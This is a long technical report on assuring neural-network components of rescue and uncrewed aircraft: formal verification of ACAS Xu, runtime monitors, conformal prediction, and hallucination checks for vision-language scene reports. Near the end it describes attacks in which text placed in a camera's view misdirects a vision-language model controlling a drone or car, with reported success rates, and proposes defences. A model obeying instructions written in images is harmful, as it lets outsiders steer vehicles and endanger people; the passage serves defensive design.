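ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Given the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, it advises "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong one (3 degrees per second). Its developers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. The program chooses among the networks according to the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height.

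Each network has 300 internal nodes called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which nodes output zero reduces the network to a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try.

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a way to avoid most of these combinations. The program looks for an input that would break a given rule. It starts with trial values that may violate some of the ReLU conditions, repairs them one after another, and splits a node into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. If it finds a valid input, the rule is false. If it can rule out every possibility, the rule holds for all inputs in the chosen range, including those that nobody tested. The researchers checked ten rules, including these:

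| Situation and rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The other aircraft is directly ahead: never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| It is far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (lower is better) | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| It is near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
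| The height difference is large: never advise a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tested |
| The height difference is large and the last advice was "weak left": advise that again or "clear of conflict" | Disproved for the one network tested |

The disproved rule revealed a real difference between a network and the original table, which the researchers planned to remove by retraining. Another rule failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged that behaviour acceptable. The usefulness of a proof therefore depends on which rule people choose to check.

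The program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers kept the rounding errors small but acknowledged that this is not a full guarantee.

### Collisions that Reluplex could not rule out

Each of the ten rules concerns only one piece of advice at a time, but a drone receives new advice every second, and a series of turns that each look reasonable can still end in a collision.

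In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns, and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed, which made the task as easy as possible for the networks. They defined a near collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet (152 m) at the same height.

They divided all near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, keeping only earlier states in which the networks would have given the necessary advice. To make this manageable, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. If a chain of states reached back to a starting point outside the system's range of about 18.5 km, they replayed it with the original networks, without rounding.

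The search usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute. In one, the networks advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the networks turned it back into that path. A system that reduces collisions overall can still cause individual ones.

The most instructive near collision may have resulted partly from how engineers represented the data. A few seconds beforehand, the network's advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the other aircraft was crossing directly behind the drone, where the measured angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The network's input therefore changed sharply even though the other aircraft had barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

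They also proved that the version with rounded inputs has no near collisions under the ideal assumptions if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 m/s). The proof does not extend to the original networks, and police drones all fly far slower. The hiker drone's speed of 8 m/s is below the networks' minimum of 30 m/s, so neither the proofs nor the failures found here apply to it directly.

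Random simulation would have been a poor substitute. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch when both aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07 when the height difference was shrinking. At that lower rate, if failures occur independently, about 93% of batches would contain none, and a developer who ran a single batch would probably conclude that the networks were safe. The encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and angles instead of following real traffic, so these figures are not accident rates.

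### What simulators leave out

Most of the evidence on TaxiNet and smaller related networks comes from a single flight simulator, X-Plane. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so a test at 20% rain would have been a test in dry weather. Julian and colleagues left a comparison with a real aircraft to future work.

A failure in simulation is still useful because engineers can look for it in reality, for example by checking whether a real aircraft's shadow falls across the camera's view. A simulation without failures is much weaker evidence. *Bayesian Safety Validation* suggests flying a representative selection of the points that passed in simulation and comparing the results. A rescue service could do this during its trials with hidden volunteers, and should include some points that failed, to find out whether the simulator produces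 failures that don't occur in flight.

A computer search also cannot find failures caused by conditions that its simulator leaves out. TaxiNet's six parameters left out snow, dirt on the lens and other vehicles. Suppose an agency uses a simulator without snow and calculates that one aerial search in 10,000 fails. If snow covers the ground on one aerial search in 1,000 and makes half of those fail, snow alone adds five failures per 10,000, five times the calculated rate. Human-led hazard analysis can help because people who know the work can suggest conditions to add to the simulator.

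### Network size and newer work on aircraft vision

Proof gets much harder as networks and images grow. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Katz and colleagues had to shrink colour images of 200 by 360 pixels from 216,000 values to 128 grey ones, and replace their original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. A thermal frame in the hiker search has 327,680 pixels. Shrinking it to 128 pixels (8 by 16) would merge 2,560 original pixels into each new one, and a person who fills about 80 would vanish.

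Another option is to simplify the network's output. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces TaxiNet's estimates to 15 combinations of five position bands and three heading bands. Each position band is 3.2 m wide, so an aircraft on the centreline and one 1.5 m to the side fall in the same band.

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied neural-network controllers for centimetre-sized gliding drones modelled on a winged seed. The training methods they tested made the networks more robust, but they judged these methods "limited in scope and usefulness".

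Other researchers are trying to replace the image generator with learned models that better predict what a camera will see. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) applies reachability analysis to such a model. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026) compares its model's images with held-out images for aircraft taxiing and a car's emergency braking. It attempts full verification only for braking, which it describes as the benchmark still open.

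*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the small taxiing network as a test case, in Katz and colleagues' combination of generator and controller. The task is to check whether the combined network's output stays within a set range around a simpler, piecewise linear approximation. This again concerns single outputs, so a correct answer does not by itself show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

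## Checking a detector in flight: NASA's monitors for emergency drones

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, neither testing nor verification alone can guarantee that a system with learned parts will behave only as its engineers anticipated. The agenda recommends adding a check that runs during operation.

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. An untrusted component, such as a neural network, performs the main task. A runtime monitor, a separate check that runs during flight, flags its untrustworthy outputs. A switch then hands control to a fallback, which is either a trusted person or a simpler, trusted behaviour. The fallback can be much more limited than the component it replaces. A drone with an unreliable route planner, for example, could climb above the trees and hover.

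Pilots already rely on such systems. In NASA's 2023 recommendations on runtime assurance, Brat and Pai describe a system in military aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. The standards body ASTM International has a standard for runtime assurance, written with drones in mind, called *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It adds an input manager, which supplies the monitor with trustworthy data, and allows a person to act as the fallback. Manufacturers can use the standard to gain acceptance for components that they cannot certify by traditional methods.

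NASA has flown small drones with runtime assurance. In tests described by Ancel (2024), the safety software ran independently of the unassured autopilot, assessed risk in real time, and could start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot. Aerial AId, NASA's emergency-drone project, attempted the harder task of monitoring what the camera software recognises.

### Three conditions for a safe switch

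Slagel and colleagues proved a general rule for when such a system stays safe. They used Plaidypvs, a proof tool for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, which Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS*, describe. The rule has three conditions:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback could safely take over.
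2. From any safe state, the untrusted component can run until the monitor's next check without making the system unsafe. At that check, either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback could still safely take over.
3. Once the fallback takes over, it can keep the system safe indefinitely.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 5 m above the treetops and never descends faster than 3 m per second. The monitor checks the drone's height every half second, so the drone can sink 1.5 m between checks. The fallback brakes at 2 m/s², which takes another 2.25 m (3² ÷ (2 × 2)). The monitor must therefore trigger the fallback whenever the drone is less than 8.75 m above the treetops (5 + 1.5 + 2.25). If it checked only every two seconds, the limit would be 13.25 m. Engineers can calculate this limit without understanding the untrusted program, provided they can enforce the drone's maximum speed of descent.

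NASA worked with fairly simple flight-control examples like this one. Slagel and colleagues call their vision monitors a natural extension of the same design, but they did not prove the three conditions for a person detector. A monitor can measure the drone's height above the trees but has no comparable measure of how close a detector is to missing somebody.

Brat and Pai also require that conditions that disable the monitored component not disable the monitor or the fallback. A monitor that uses the same dim thermal image as the detector may fail along with it. Their recommendations cover only safety, not how well the system performs its task, so a check for missed hikers is outside their scope.

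### What NASA proposed and what it built

NASA planned two years of work on Aerial AId but closed the project after nine months. The team never finished the rules for working out a person's stance from the positions of their joints, or the runtime assurance for the stance system. It did build a working prototype around a single detector, YOLOv11, which it had trained to find pedestrians and cars.

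| Monitor | What raises a flag | Status when the project closed |
|---|---|---|
| Box size against height | A "person" far too large or small for the drone's height | Proposed |
| Flickering label | A person alternates between "standing" and "laying" several times in a short period | Proposed |
| Brief appearance | A person appears in very few frames | Proposed |
| Disagreement between two models | One model reports a standing person, the other a person lying down | Proposed |
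| Unfamiliar input | The detector labels a bear as a standing person | Proposed |
| Image quality | Too much light has washed out the picture | Measurements built, separate monitor proposed |
| Predicted correctness | A second network predicts that the box or label is wrong | Built |

### Checking a box against the drone's height

The size check is conventional arithmetic. For a camera that points straight down,

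length in pixels = focal length in pixels × true length ÷ height.

Suppose the hiker drone's colour camera has a focal length of 3,000 pixels. From 60 m, a 1.7 m person lying down spans about 85 pixels (3,000 × 1.7 ÷ 60). If the detector draws a 400-pixel box and labels it "person", the object would have to be 8 m long (400 × 60 ÷ 3,000), so the monitor flags the detection.

The calculation also needs the camera's tilt. If the camera points 30 degrees below the horizon, the line of sight to the ground is 120 m long and the same person spans about 43 pixels. A monitor that left out the tilt would calculate a length of 0.85 m and flag a real adult as too small. A height reading of 30 m instead of 60 m would cause the same mistake, so a faulty height sensor can disable this monitor too.

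An 8 m box may also contain several casualties lying close together. The software should flag such a box for a closer look and never delete it.

### Labels that flicker and people who vanish

NASA's prototype gives its monitors ten consecutive frames at a time. At 30 frames per second, the minimum rate the AI team wanted from the camera, ten frames last a third of a second. That may be long enough to catch rapid flickering, but in NASA's footage, the label for a person signalling for help switched more slowly between "standing" and "laying". The label could easily stay the same throughout one group, so the monitor would have to compare labels over several seconds to detect the change.

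The check for brief appearances is riskier. NASA treats a person who appears in very few frames as a probable hallucination, a report of something that isn't there. This makes sense over an open car park, where a real person would stay visible. In a wood, the hiker may be visible through the branches in only five frames, and a monitor that removed short-lived boxes would hide the person being searched for.

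### When two models disagree

In NASA's stance design, the first YOLO model draws a box around each person and estimates their stance. A second model locates the head and main joints inside that box, and written rules estimate the stance again from their positions. In one test image, the first model reported a walking person, while the joint positions indicated one lying down. Such a mismatch is reason enough to ask a person to look, so the monitor doesn't have to determine which estimate is right.

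However, both models belong to the same YOLO family and use the same image, so blur or darkness can mislead both. The second model also works only inside boxes the first has drawn, so if the first misses a casualty, there is no second estimate to compare.

### Unfamiliar scenes and poor images

Out-of-distribution detection means checking whether an input differs from the data a model was trained on. A neural network converts each image into a list of internal numbers called features. Engineers record the features of the training images, and in flight the monitor measures how far each new image's features are from those of the training images. One common distance uses the same formula as the navigation consistency test but replaces the filter's prediction with the average and spread of the training features. NASA's version would give each detection a "surprise" score.

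Someone has to choose the distance beyond which a frame is flagged. If 5% of ordinary frames exceed it, the 10,000 frames of a hiker search will produce 500 flags even when nothing is unusual.

A detector can be right about an unfamiliar image. For example, a dark jacket on fresh snow may be easy to detect even if the training images contained no snow. Errors on images that seem familiar are more dangerous. A detector may mistake a boulder for a crouching person because the two produce similar features, which also keeps the monitor from flagging the image.

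Image quality is easier to measure. NASA's prototype measures contrast, blur, noise, shadow and rain streaks in each frame. ASSURE (2021), a university alliance that does drone research for the FAA, demonstrated an image-quality metric that could help engineers decide how much extra safety margin a flight controller needs in poor visibility. In the hiker search, the operator could use a similar measurement to decide when to repeat a strip at a lower height. It applies to the whole frame, so it works even when the detector hasn't reported anyone.

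### A second network that predicts errors

NASA's monitors are small neural networks that predict when the detector is wrong. Their inputs include the image measurements, the detector's label and confidence, the shape and position of the box, and how these vary over recent frames. The monitors are Bayesian neural networks, which represent each internal parameter as a range of possible values instead of a single number. They therefore produce many answers for each detection, and widely scattered answers indicate high uncertainty.

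One network predicts how accurate the box is, another whether the label is correct, and a third combines the two in a measure that NASA calls calibrated confidence:

calibrated confidence = IoU × (1 if the predicted label is correct, 0 if it is wrong).

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The calibrated confidence is then 0.6 if the label is correct and zero if it is wrong. Nobody knows the true box or label in flight, so the network has to predict the calibrated confidence from its inputs.

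This measure is too strict for very small objects. In the hiker drone's thermal image, a person lying down fills about 5 by 16 pixels. If the box is two pixels too far to one side, its IoU falls to 0.43 (48 ÷ 112). Yet the error on the ground is only 22 cm, and the rescue team would walk straight to the hiker.

Slagel and colleagues do not report how many errors these networks caught. The networks are also learned models, so a distribution shift can cause errors in both them and the detector. According to Brat and Pai, engineers must assure a monitor at least as well as the component it checks, which is difficult when the monitor is also a neural network.

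The display's colours could be misunderstood. The prototype colours a box red when its label is highly uncertain, but the planned stance display used red for people who are lying down and may need urgent care. If the two displays were combined without changing the colours, a red box could mean either that a person may be badly hurt or that the detected object may not be a person.

### Confidence scores and how often they are right

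To measure a detector's calibration, engineers group its detections by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error.

Suppose 600 detections have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% are correct, while 400 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 50% are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.1. If this gap persists, software can correct it by lowering every score by 0.1.

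A detector with a low overall calibration error can still be dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 90% of the time in daylight but only 40% of the time at dusk. If four fifths of the test detections come from daylight, 80% are correct overall (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%), and the score appears perfectly calibrated. An agency should therefore ask for separate calibration figures for each set of operating conditions.

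### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to a model's output and guarantees how often that margin will contain the true value. It works with an existing model without retraining.

Suppose a rescue service wants to draw a circle around each map marker so that the circle contains the person at least 90% of the time. It flies over volunteers, collects 99 finds that were not used in training, and measures the distance between each marker and the person's actual position. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 6 m. In later missions, it draws a circle with a radius of 6 m around every marker.

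The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If a new find is like the test finds, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th-smallest test error is therefore at least 90%. In general, with n test cases and an accepted error rate α, engineers use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. They don't need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

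A similar calculation can limit missed detections. For each of 99 visible volunteers, the service records the highest score of any box drawn on that person, or zero if there is no box. If it sets the detector's threshold at the tenth-lowest of those scores, the chance of missing the next comparable person is at most 10%. If ten or more volunteers got no box, the tenth-lowest score is zero and no useful threshold can guarantee that limit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the same principle to safety alerts, with a miss rate the user chooses.

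### Runways, refuelling and spacecraft

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) tested the method on aerial images of runways. A landing system needs a box that contains the whole runway, because later steps use the runway's corners to calculate the aircraft's position. Two YOLO detectors scored at least 96.9 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap, but their boxes rarely contained the whole runway. Their scores fell to about 1 when the measure also required full containment.

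The researchers used conformal prediction to widen the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the version. They wanted the boxes to contain the runway at least 70% of the time and achieved 73.9% to 77.1%. The excess probably came from a cautious correction for possible errors on each of the four sides. A target of 70% is too low for a real landing, and a higher one would require larger boxes. These percentages count only runways that the detector found, because a missed runway has no box to widen.

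*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) describes a system that estimates the distance between the receiving aircraft's fuel probe and the drogue, the basket it must connect with. Conformal prediction gives a margin of error for that estimate, which the planner takes into account as it guides the aircraft in. A drone descending between trees could use the same method to keep its distance from them.

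The guarantee fails if the new images differ from those used for calibration. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) showed this in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, using a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation. They calibrated the method on computer-generated images and tested it on real ones. On up to 43.5% of the real images, the method produced a plausible set of answers that excluded the true one, and nothing in the output indicated that the guarantee had failed.

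They then used another neural network to make the computer-generated calibration images look like real photographs. This left the spacecraft's position unchanged, so the original labels remained correct and nobody had to label a real image. These undetected failures fell to at most 3.3%, and the guarantee held again for accepted error rates of 10% or more. A rescue service could try the same method, using unlabelled images from dusk flights to make its labelled daylight photographs look as if they were taken at dusk. It would have to check that the conversion did not erase people who are only a few pixels wide.

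The guarantee can also fail when some kinds of image become more or less common, even if each kind looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this by changing how common each class of medical image was. In a drone search, this could happen if most test volunteers stood upright but most real casualties lie on the ground.

Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average. It does not extend to every subgroup (*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, 2026), so the 6 m circles could contain nearly everybody in meadows and far fewer people under trees.

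### How many flags a monitor produces

Suppose a detector reports 1,000 objects in a flooded town and 50 of the reports are wrong. A monitor flags 90% of the wrong reports and 5% of the correct ones. It sends about 93 for review (45 + 47.5) and misses 5 errors. Only about half of the flagged reports are wrong, because correct reports far outnumber wrong ones.

Using several monitors together catches more errors but also raises more false flags. If seven monitors each flag 5% of correct reports independently, about 30% of correct reports get at least one flag (1 − 0.95⁷). The reviewer then receives about 287 correct reports, instead of 48 with a single monitor. Requiring two monitors to agree would cut that to about 42, but it would also miss errors that only one monitor can detect, such as the 8 m "person".

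The hiker search has the opposite balance, with about 100 false alarms and only four correct reports. The same monitor would flag 90 of the false alarms and leave about 14 reports unflagged, nearly four of them correct. This would save the operator a lot of work. But all four correct reports show the same half-hidden hiker, so whatever makes one look suspicious will probably affect the others too. If the software hid flagged reports, all four could disappear from the screen.

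### Checks for people the detector never reported

Most of these monitors assess reported detections, so they cannot flag a person the detector missed. Finding such a person requires other evidence.

Software can check whether the images are detailed enough. NASA's hardware team used 24 pixels per metre as its minimum for reliable identification by AI. The hiker drone's thermal camera spreads 640 pixels over 69 m, or about 9 pixels per metre. To reach 24, the drone would have to fly strips about 27 m wide, which would mean 38 strips instead of 15 and about 79 minutes of flying. A detector may still notice a warm spot with fewer pixels, but the software could warn the commander that the images fall below the standard.

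A second sensor can find people the first misses, and NASA wanted to carry a thermal camera alongside the colour camera. The thermal camera would help least where branches hide people from both.

When there are many casualties, two passes can also give a rough estimate of how many people the drone has missed. Suppose the first pass finds 20 people and the second finds 18, including 12 from the first. The second pass found 12 of the 20 known people, or 60%, so its 18 finds suggest a total of about 30. The two passes found 26 different people, so they missed about four. If the same people are hard to see on both passes, the true number missed is higher. This method gives no useful estimate in a search for a single missing hiker.

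An agency can also use the heated dummies from its advance recall tests to check the detector under mission conditions. Suppose the ground team hides three of them under nearby trees before the search. A detector with 90% recall would find all three about 73% of the time, while one with 40% recall would do so about 6% of the time. If the detector misses one, the commander has good reason to doubt a search that finds no one. The dummies must be as hard to see as an injured person, because a detector that finds a warm dummy in a clearing may still miss a person under trees.

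Software could instead insert pictures of people into the video. This is quicker and tests the detector and the display, but it would not reveal a dirty lens or a camera pointing the wrong way.

### The operator as the fallback

When a monitor flags a result, Slagel and colleagues would initially send it to a human reviewer. They suggest that a more capable detector on the ground could later take over the review. That detector could repeat the first one's mistake if its training images had the same gaps.

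A human reviewer can fail for the same reason as the detector. If darkness makes the hiker indistinguishable from the ground in the image, looking at that image again will not help. The reviewer needs to be able to order another pass, switch cameras or send somebody on foot.

Aerial AId closed before a planned demonstration over a mock emergency, so NASA never tested reviewers with these monitors in that setting. The studies of NOMAD's online workers and of the drone squads after Hurricane Ian show that people overlook things on a screen, but neither measured how well people correct a detector's errors under time pressure. So a rescue service should not assume that its reviewers will catch most of the detector's errors.

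Even a careful reviewer could run out of time. Reviewing all 93 flags at 20 seconds each takes 31 minutes, as long as the whole hiker search. At 25 seconds each, it takes almost 39 minutes, and the last result arrives about eight minutes after the drone has finished. The software should put the most urgent flags first and keep unreviewed ones on the map, clearly marked as unconfirmed.

Suppose the reviewer recognises 80% of the 45 flagged errors. The other nine reach the crew along with the five that the monitor missed, for a total of 14 of the original 50. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the 48 correct reports, about two real finds are lost, which in a search for people could be worse than all 14 remaining errors.

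Reviewers may also come to accept the computer's answer without checking it properly, a tendency known as automation bias. The display could reduce this by hiding the detector's label until the reviewer has judged the image. A service can measure the problem in training by mixing flags known to be wrong and flags known to show people into a realistic stream, using the mission's time limit, and counting the errors reviewers accept and the people they reject.

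## False statements in AI-written scene reports

A written report is harder to check than a box drawn by a detector, which a reviewer can check by looking at the part of the image inside it. If an AI model writes that a bridge is passable, the reviewer first has to work out which part of which image supports the statement, and there may be none.

### From picture to sentence

A vision-language model has three parts, as Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHAI*, a study of attacks on drones and robotic cars. A vision encoder, a neural network, turns the image into lists of numbers. A tokenizer splits the operator's question into word pieces and turns those into lists of numbers too. A language model takes both sets of numbers, calculates how likely each word piece is to come next, adds one of the pieces to the answer, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

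The same procedure can produce a description, an answer or a flight instruction, depending on the prompt. Burbano and colleagues cite systems that infer the weather from onboard images, find a target described in words, or plan a disaster mission or an emergency landing. In the planning systems, the learned model writes the plan and a conventional controller carries it out.

Each new word in an AI-written report depends on the image and the words before it, and no step checks the finished sentence against the image. *DisasterAgent* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with satellite images from before and after an explosion. Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, labelled the explosion a tsunami, then described coastal erosion and shoreline changes that had not happened. These details all fit the wrong label, so the report was coherent and gave a reader no reason to doubt it.

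Product announcements do not always make clear whether a drone includes a vision-language model. In March, the US manufacturer BRINC (2026) advertised its Guardian drone as having a "cutting-edge camera and advanced autonomy" and a Starlink satellite connection, none of which requires such a model. An agency should therefore ask the manufacturer whether the software writes scene descriptions, which model it uses, and whether the text can affect the flight.

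### Scores on disaster images

The best-documented tests use research image collections. *DisasterM3* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on pairs of satellite images from before and after a disaster. Li and colleagues repeated parts of that test with newer models in November 2026. *DisasterBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pictures from low-flying drones and published results for 21 models in June. *DisasterVLG* (Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues, November 2026) used ground-level photographs from social media.

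| Test | Model | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, satellite, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Name the type of disaster | 79.6% |
| | GPT-4.1 | Say how objects relate in space | 64.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | Count damaged buildings | 25.5% |
| | GPT-4.1 | Estimate the area of damaged road | 25.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, drone, June 2026 | GPT-5 | All questions | 84.8% |
| | GPT-5 | Analyse collapsed buildings | 74.6% |
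| | GPT-5 | Assess risk before a disaster | 66.7% |
| Li and colleagues, satellite, November 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Name the type of disaster | 74.2% |
| Diba and colleagues, ground level, November 2026 | GPT-5 | Name the type of incident | 78.9% |

Guessing would score 20% on the four satellite tasks from 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the strongest current models may do better.

Counting was the clearest weakness. The wrong options in Wang and colleagues' test differed from the true number by 20% or 40%, so if 50 buildings were damaged, a model might have to choose between 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. GPT-4.1 chose correctly about one time in four, and the best model did so 34.8% of the time. Li and colleagues asked for a number instead of offering choices, and three newer models were off by 27 to 33 buildings on average. The change of format rules out a direct comparison with the 2025 results.

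After Wang and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on disaster images, GPT-4.1 rated its descriptions 3.90 out of 5 on average, up from 1.75, but its accuracy at counting damaged buildings barely changed, from 34.2% to 34.3%. An agency that judges such a product by how well its reports read could easily miss that the counting hasn't improved.

*DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models were better at recognising visible damage than at recognising what a building was for. A rescue service needs to know both, because a damaged hospital and a damaged warehouse call for different responses.

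Diba and colleagues measured location accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a model draws wrong boxes or misses regions it should have marked. GPT-5 scored 62.8 out of 100 for placing boxes and 55.9 when each box also had to match the right phrase in its description.

Invented content is harder to measure. In the same study, GPT-5's captions scored 64.8 out of 100 for agreement with reference captions. True details that the reference leaves out also lower this score, so it doesn't measure the share of statements that were false. GPT-5 had also drafted most of the references, which may have raised its score.

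Models also scored better on advice than on facts. In Li and colleagues' test, Kimi K2.6 scored 1.37 out of 5 for describing the damage and 2.96 for advising on recovery. Advice such as "clear the roads and set up temporary shelter" suits many disasters, so a model can give it without understanding the images. A commander therefore can't infer from sensible advice that the description above it is accurate.

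Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model could guess the answers without seeing the images. Given only the questions and answer choices, a small model they had trained on similar questions got 57.9% right, compared with 72.6% with the images. Five other small models scored below 57.9% even with the images. The researchers had also kept only questions on which several strong models, including GPT-5, agreed, so those models' high scores may overstate their ability.

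### Three checks on "Is the bridge passable?"

Suppose the ground team in the hiker search has to drive over a small bridge after heavy rain. The drone photographs the bridge, the operator asks the model whether it is passable, and the model answers yes. But the far end of the deck is covered by shallow brown water that looks like mud.

The operator can first ask the model to mark the part of the image that supports its answer. A box around the bridge shows only that there is a bridge, so the operator should ask for separate boxes for the deck, the road at each end and the water's edge. If trees hide the far end, the model should have nothing to mark there, and the answer "passable" is less well supported. The model may still draw a box in the wrong place, as GPT-5's scores show, so a person has to check the boxes.

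The operator can also check the model by asking about things they know are absent. Diba and colleagues' collection includes up to five such questions per image, such as whether fire engines are visible in a picture without any. If the model reports a fire engine on the empty bridge, the operator should distrust its other answers about that image. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a model that wrongly says yes to one in five such questions would still pass five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵) if its errors are independent. The model could also be right about fire engines and wrong about shallow water.

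A separate detector or a map gives the operator evidence from outside the language model. Li and colleagues used a neural network that sorts roads into undamaged, flooded and covered by debris. If it marks the far end of the bridge as flooded, it contradicts the language model's report, and a person has to decide which is right. With such specialised tools, Li and colleagues' system named the type of disaster correctly in 95.5% of cases, compared with 70.3% for the same language model alone. The average error in counting buildings fell from 30 to 19. Some of the tools had been trained on images from the same collection as the test images, so the gain could be smaller in a new place.

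A map might show that the bridge is for pedestrians only, which the model could not detect from above. But the map was made before the flood, and neither it nor the detector can show whether the current has washed away the ground under a pier, so a crew member still has to inspect the bridge before anyone drives over it.

### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

The operator can also ask the same question several times. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so its answers can differ. If the answers about the bridge contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

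Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording, because differently worded answers, such as "cars can cross" and "the bridge is open to vehicles", can mean the same thing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the method in three steps: collect several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. "Cars can cross" and "people can cross on foot" go into different groups because the first implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first.

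*HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose that six of ten answers say the bridge is passable, three say debris blocks it, and one says the picture doesn't show enough. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The score is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would score 0.

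An answer can score 0 and still be wrong. If the brown water looks like mud, the model may output "passable" all ten times. Semantic entropy mainly catches made-up answers that change each time, so it misses an error that is repeated every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) also warns that the method fails in some situations.

A software setting can make the score 0. Li and colleagues set their model to choose the most likely word piece every time, which makes its reports reproducible. If asked the same question ten times, such a system would normally give identical answers, whether or not the model had good evidence. An agency should check this setting before relying on repeated answers.

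Ten answers are also a small sample. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). More samples take more time and computing power. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the software may have to test each pair in both directions.

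Long reports need a different version of the check, because two reports almost never mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests one claim at a time against 25 repeated answers and groups the answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The software could do this for the few statements in a scene report that affect where people go, such as the one about the bridge.

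If the drone has enough battery, taking a second photograph from a lower angle would help more than asking the AI about the first one again, because the new photograph might show light reflecting off the water.

### Written text in the scene

A vision-language model can read signs, which creates a risk that a simple person detector does not have. Burbano and colleagues found in 2025 that text placed in a camera's view can misdirect a model that helps control a vehicle. In simulation, their attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases against a system that tracks objects from the air, and in up to 72.8% against one that chooses emergency landing sites. With a real robotic car, the best results were success rates of at least 87%. The attacker needed no access to the vehicle or its software. In some of the driving examples, the model made the right decision despite the text.

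Burbano and colleagues call for more research on filters, on training models to resist instructions written in images, and on methods with provable protection. A filter that removed all text from the images would be dangerous in rescue work, because people stranded by a flood may write "HELP" on a roof, and a "bridge closed" sign may be the best evidence in the picture.

A safer design would let the model report text but never follow it as an instruction. For example, the model could report that a sign at the bridge reads "closed", attach a picture, and leave the crew to find out whether the sign dates from today or from last month's roadworks. Conventional software should accept only a short list of flight commands from the model and check each against the map, the drone's height and the mission. A command to land away from the dock should also need the operator's approval. These limits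 reduce what a misled model can make the drone do, but a false sign could still lead to a false report.

### Reports that link statements to evidence

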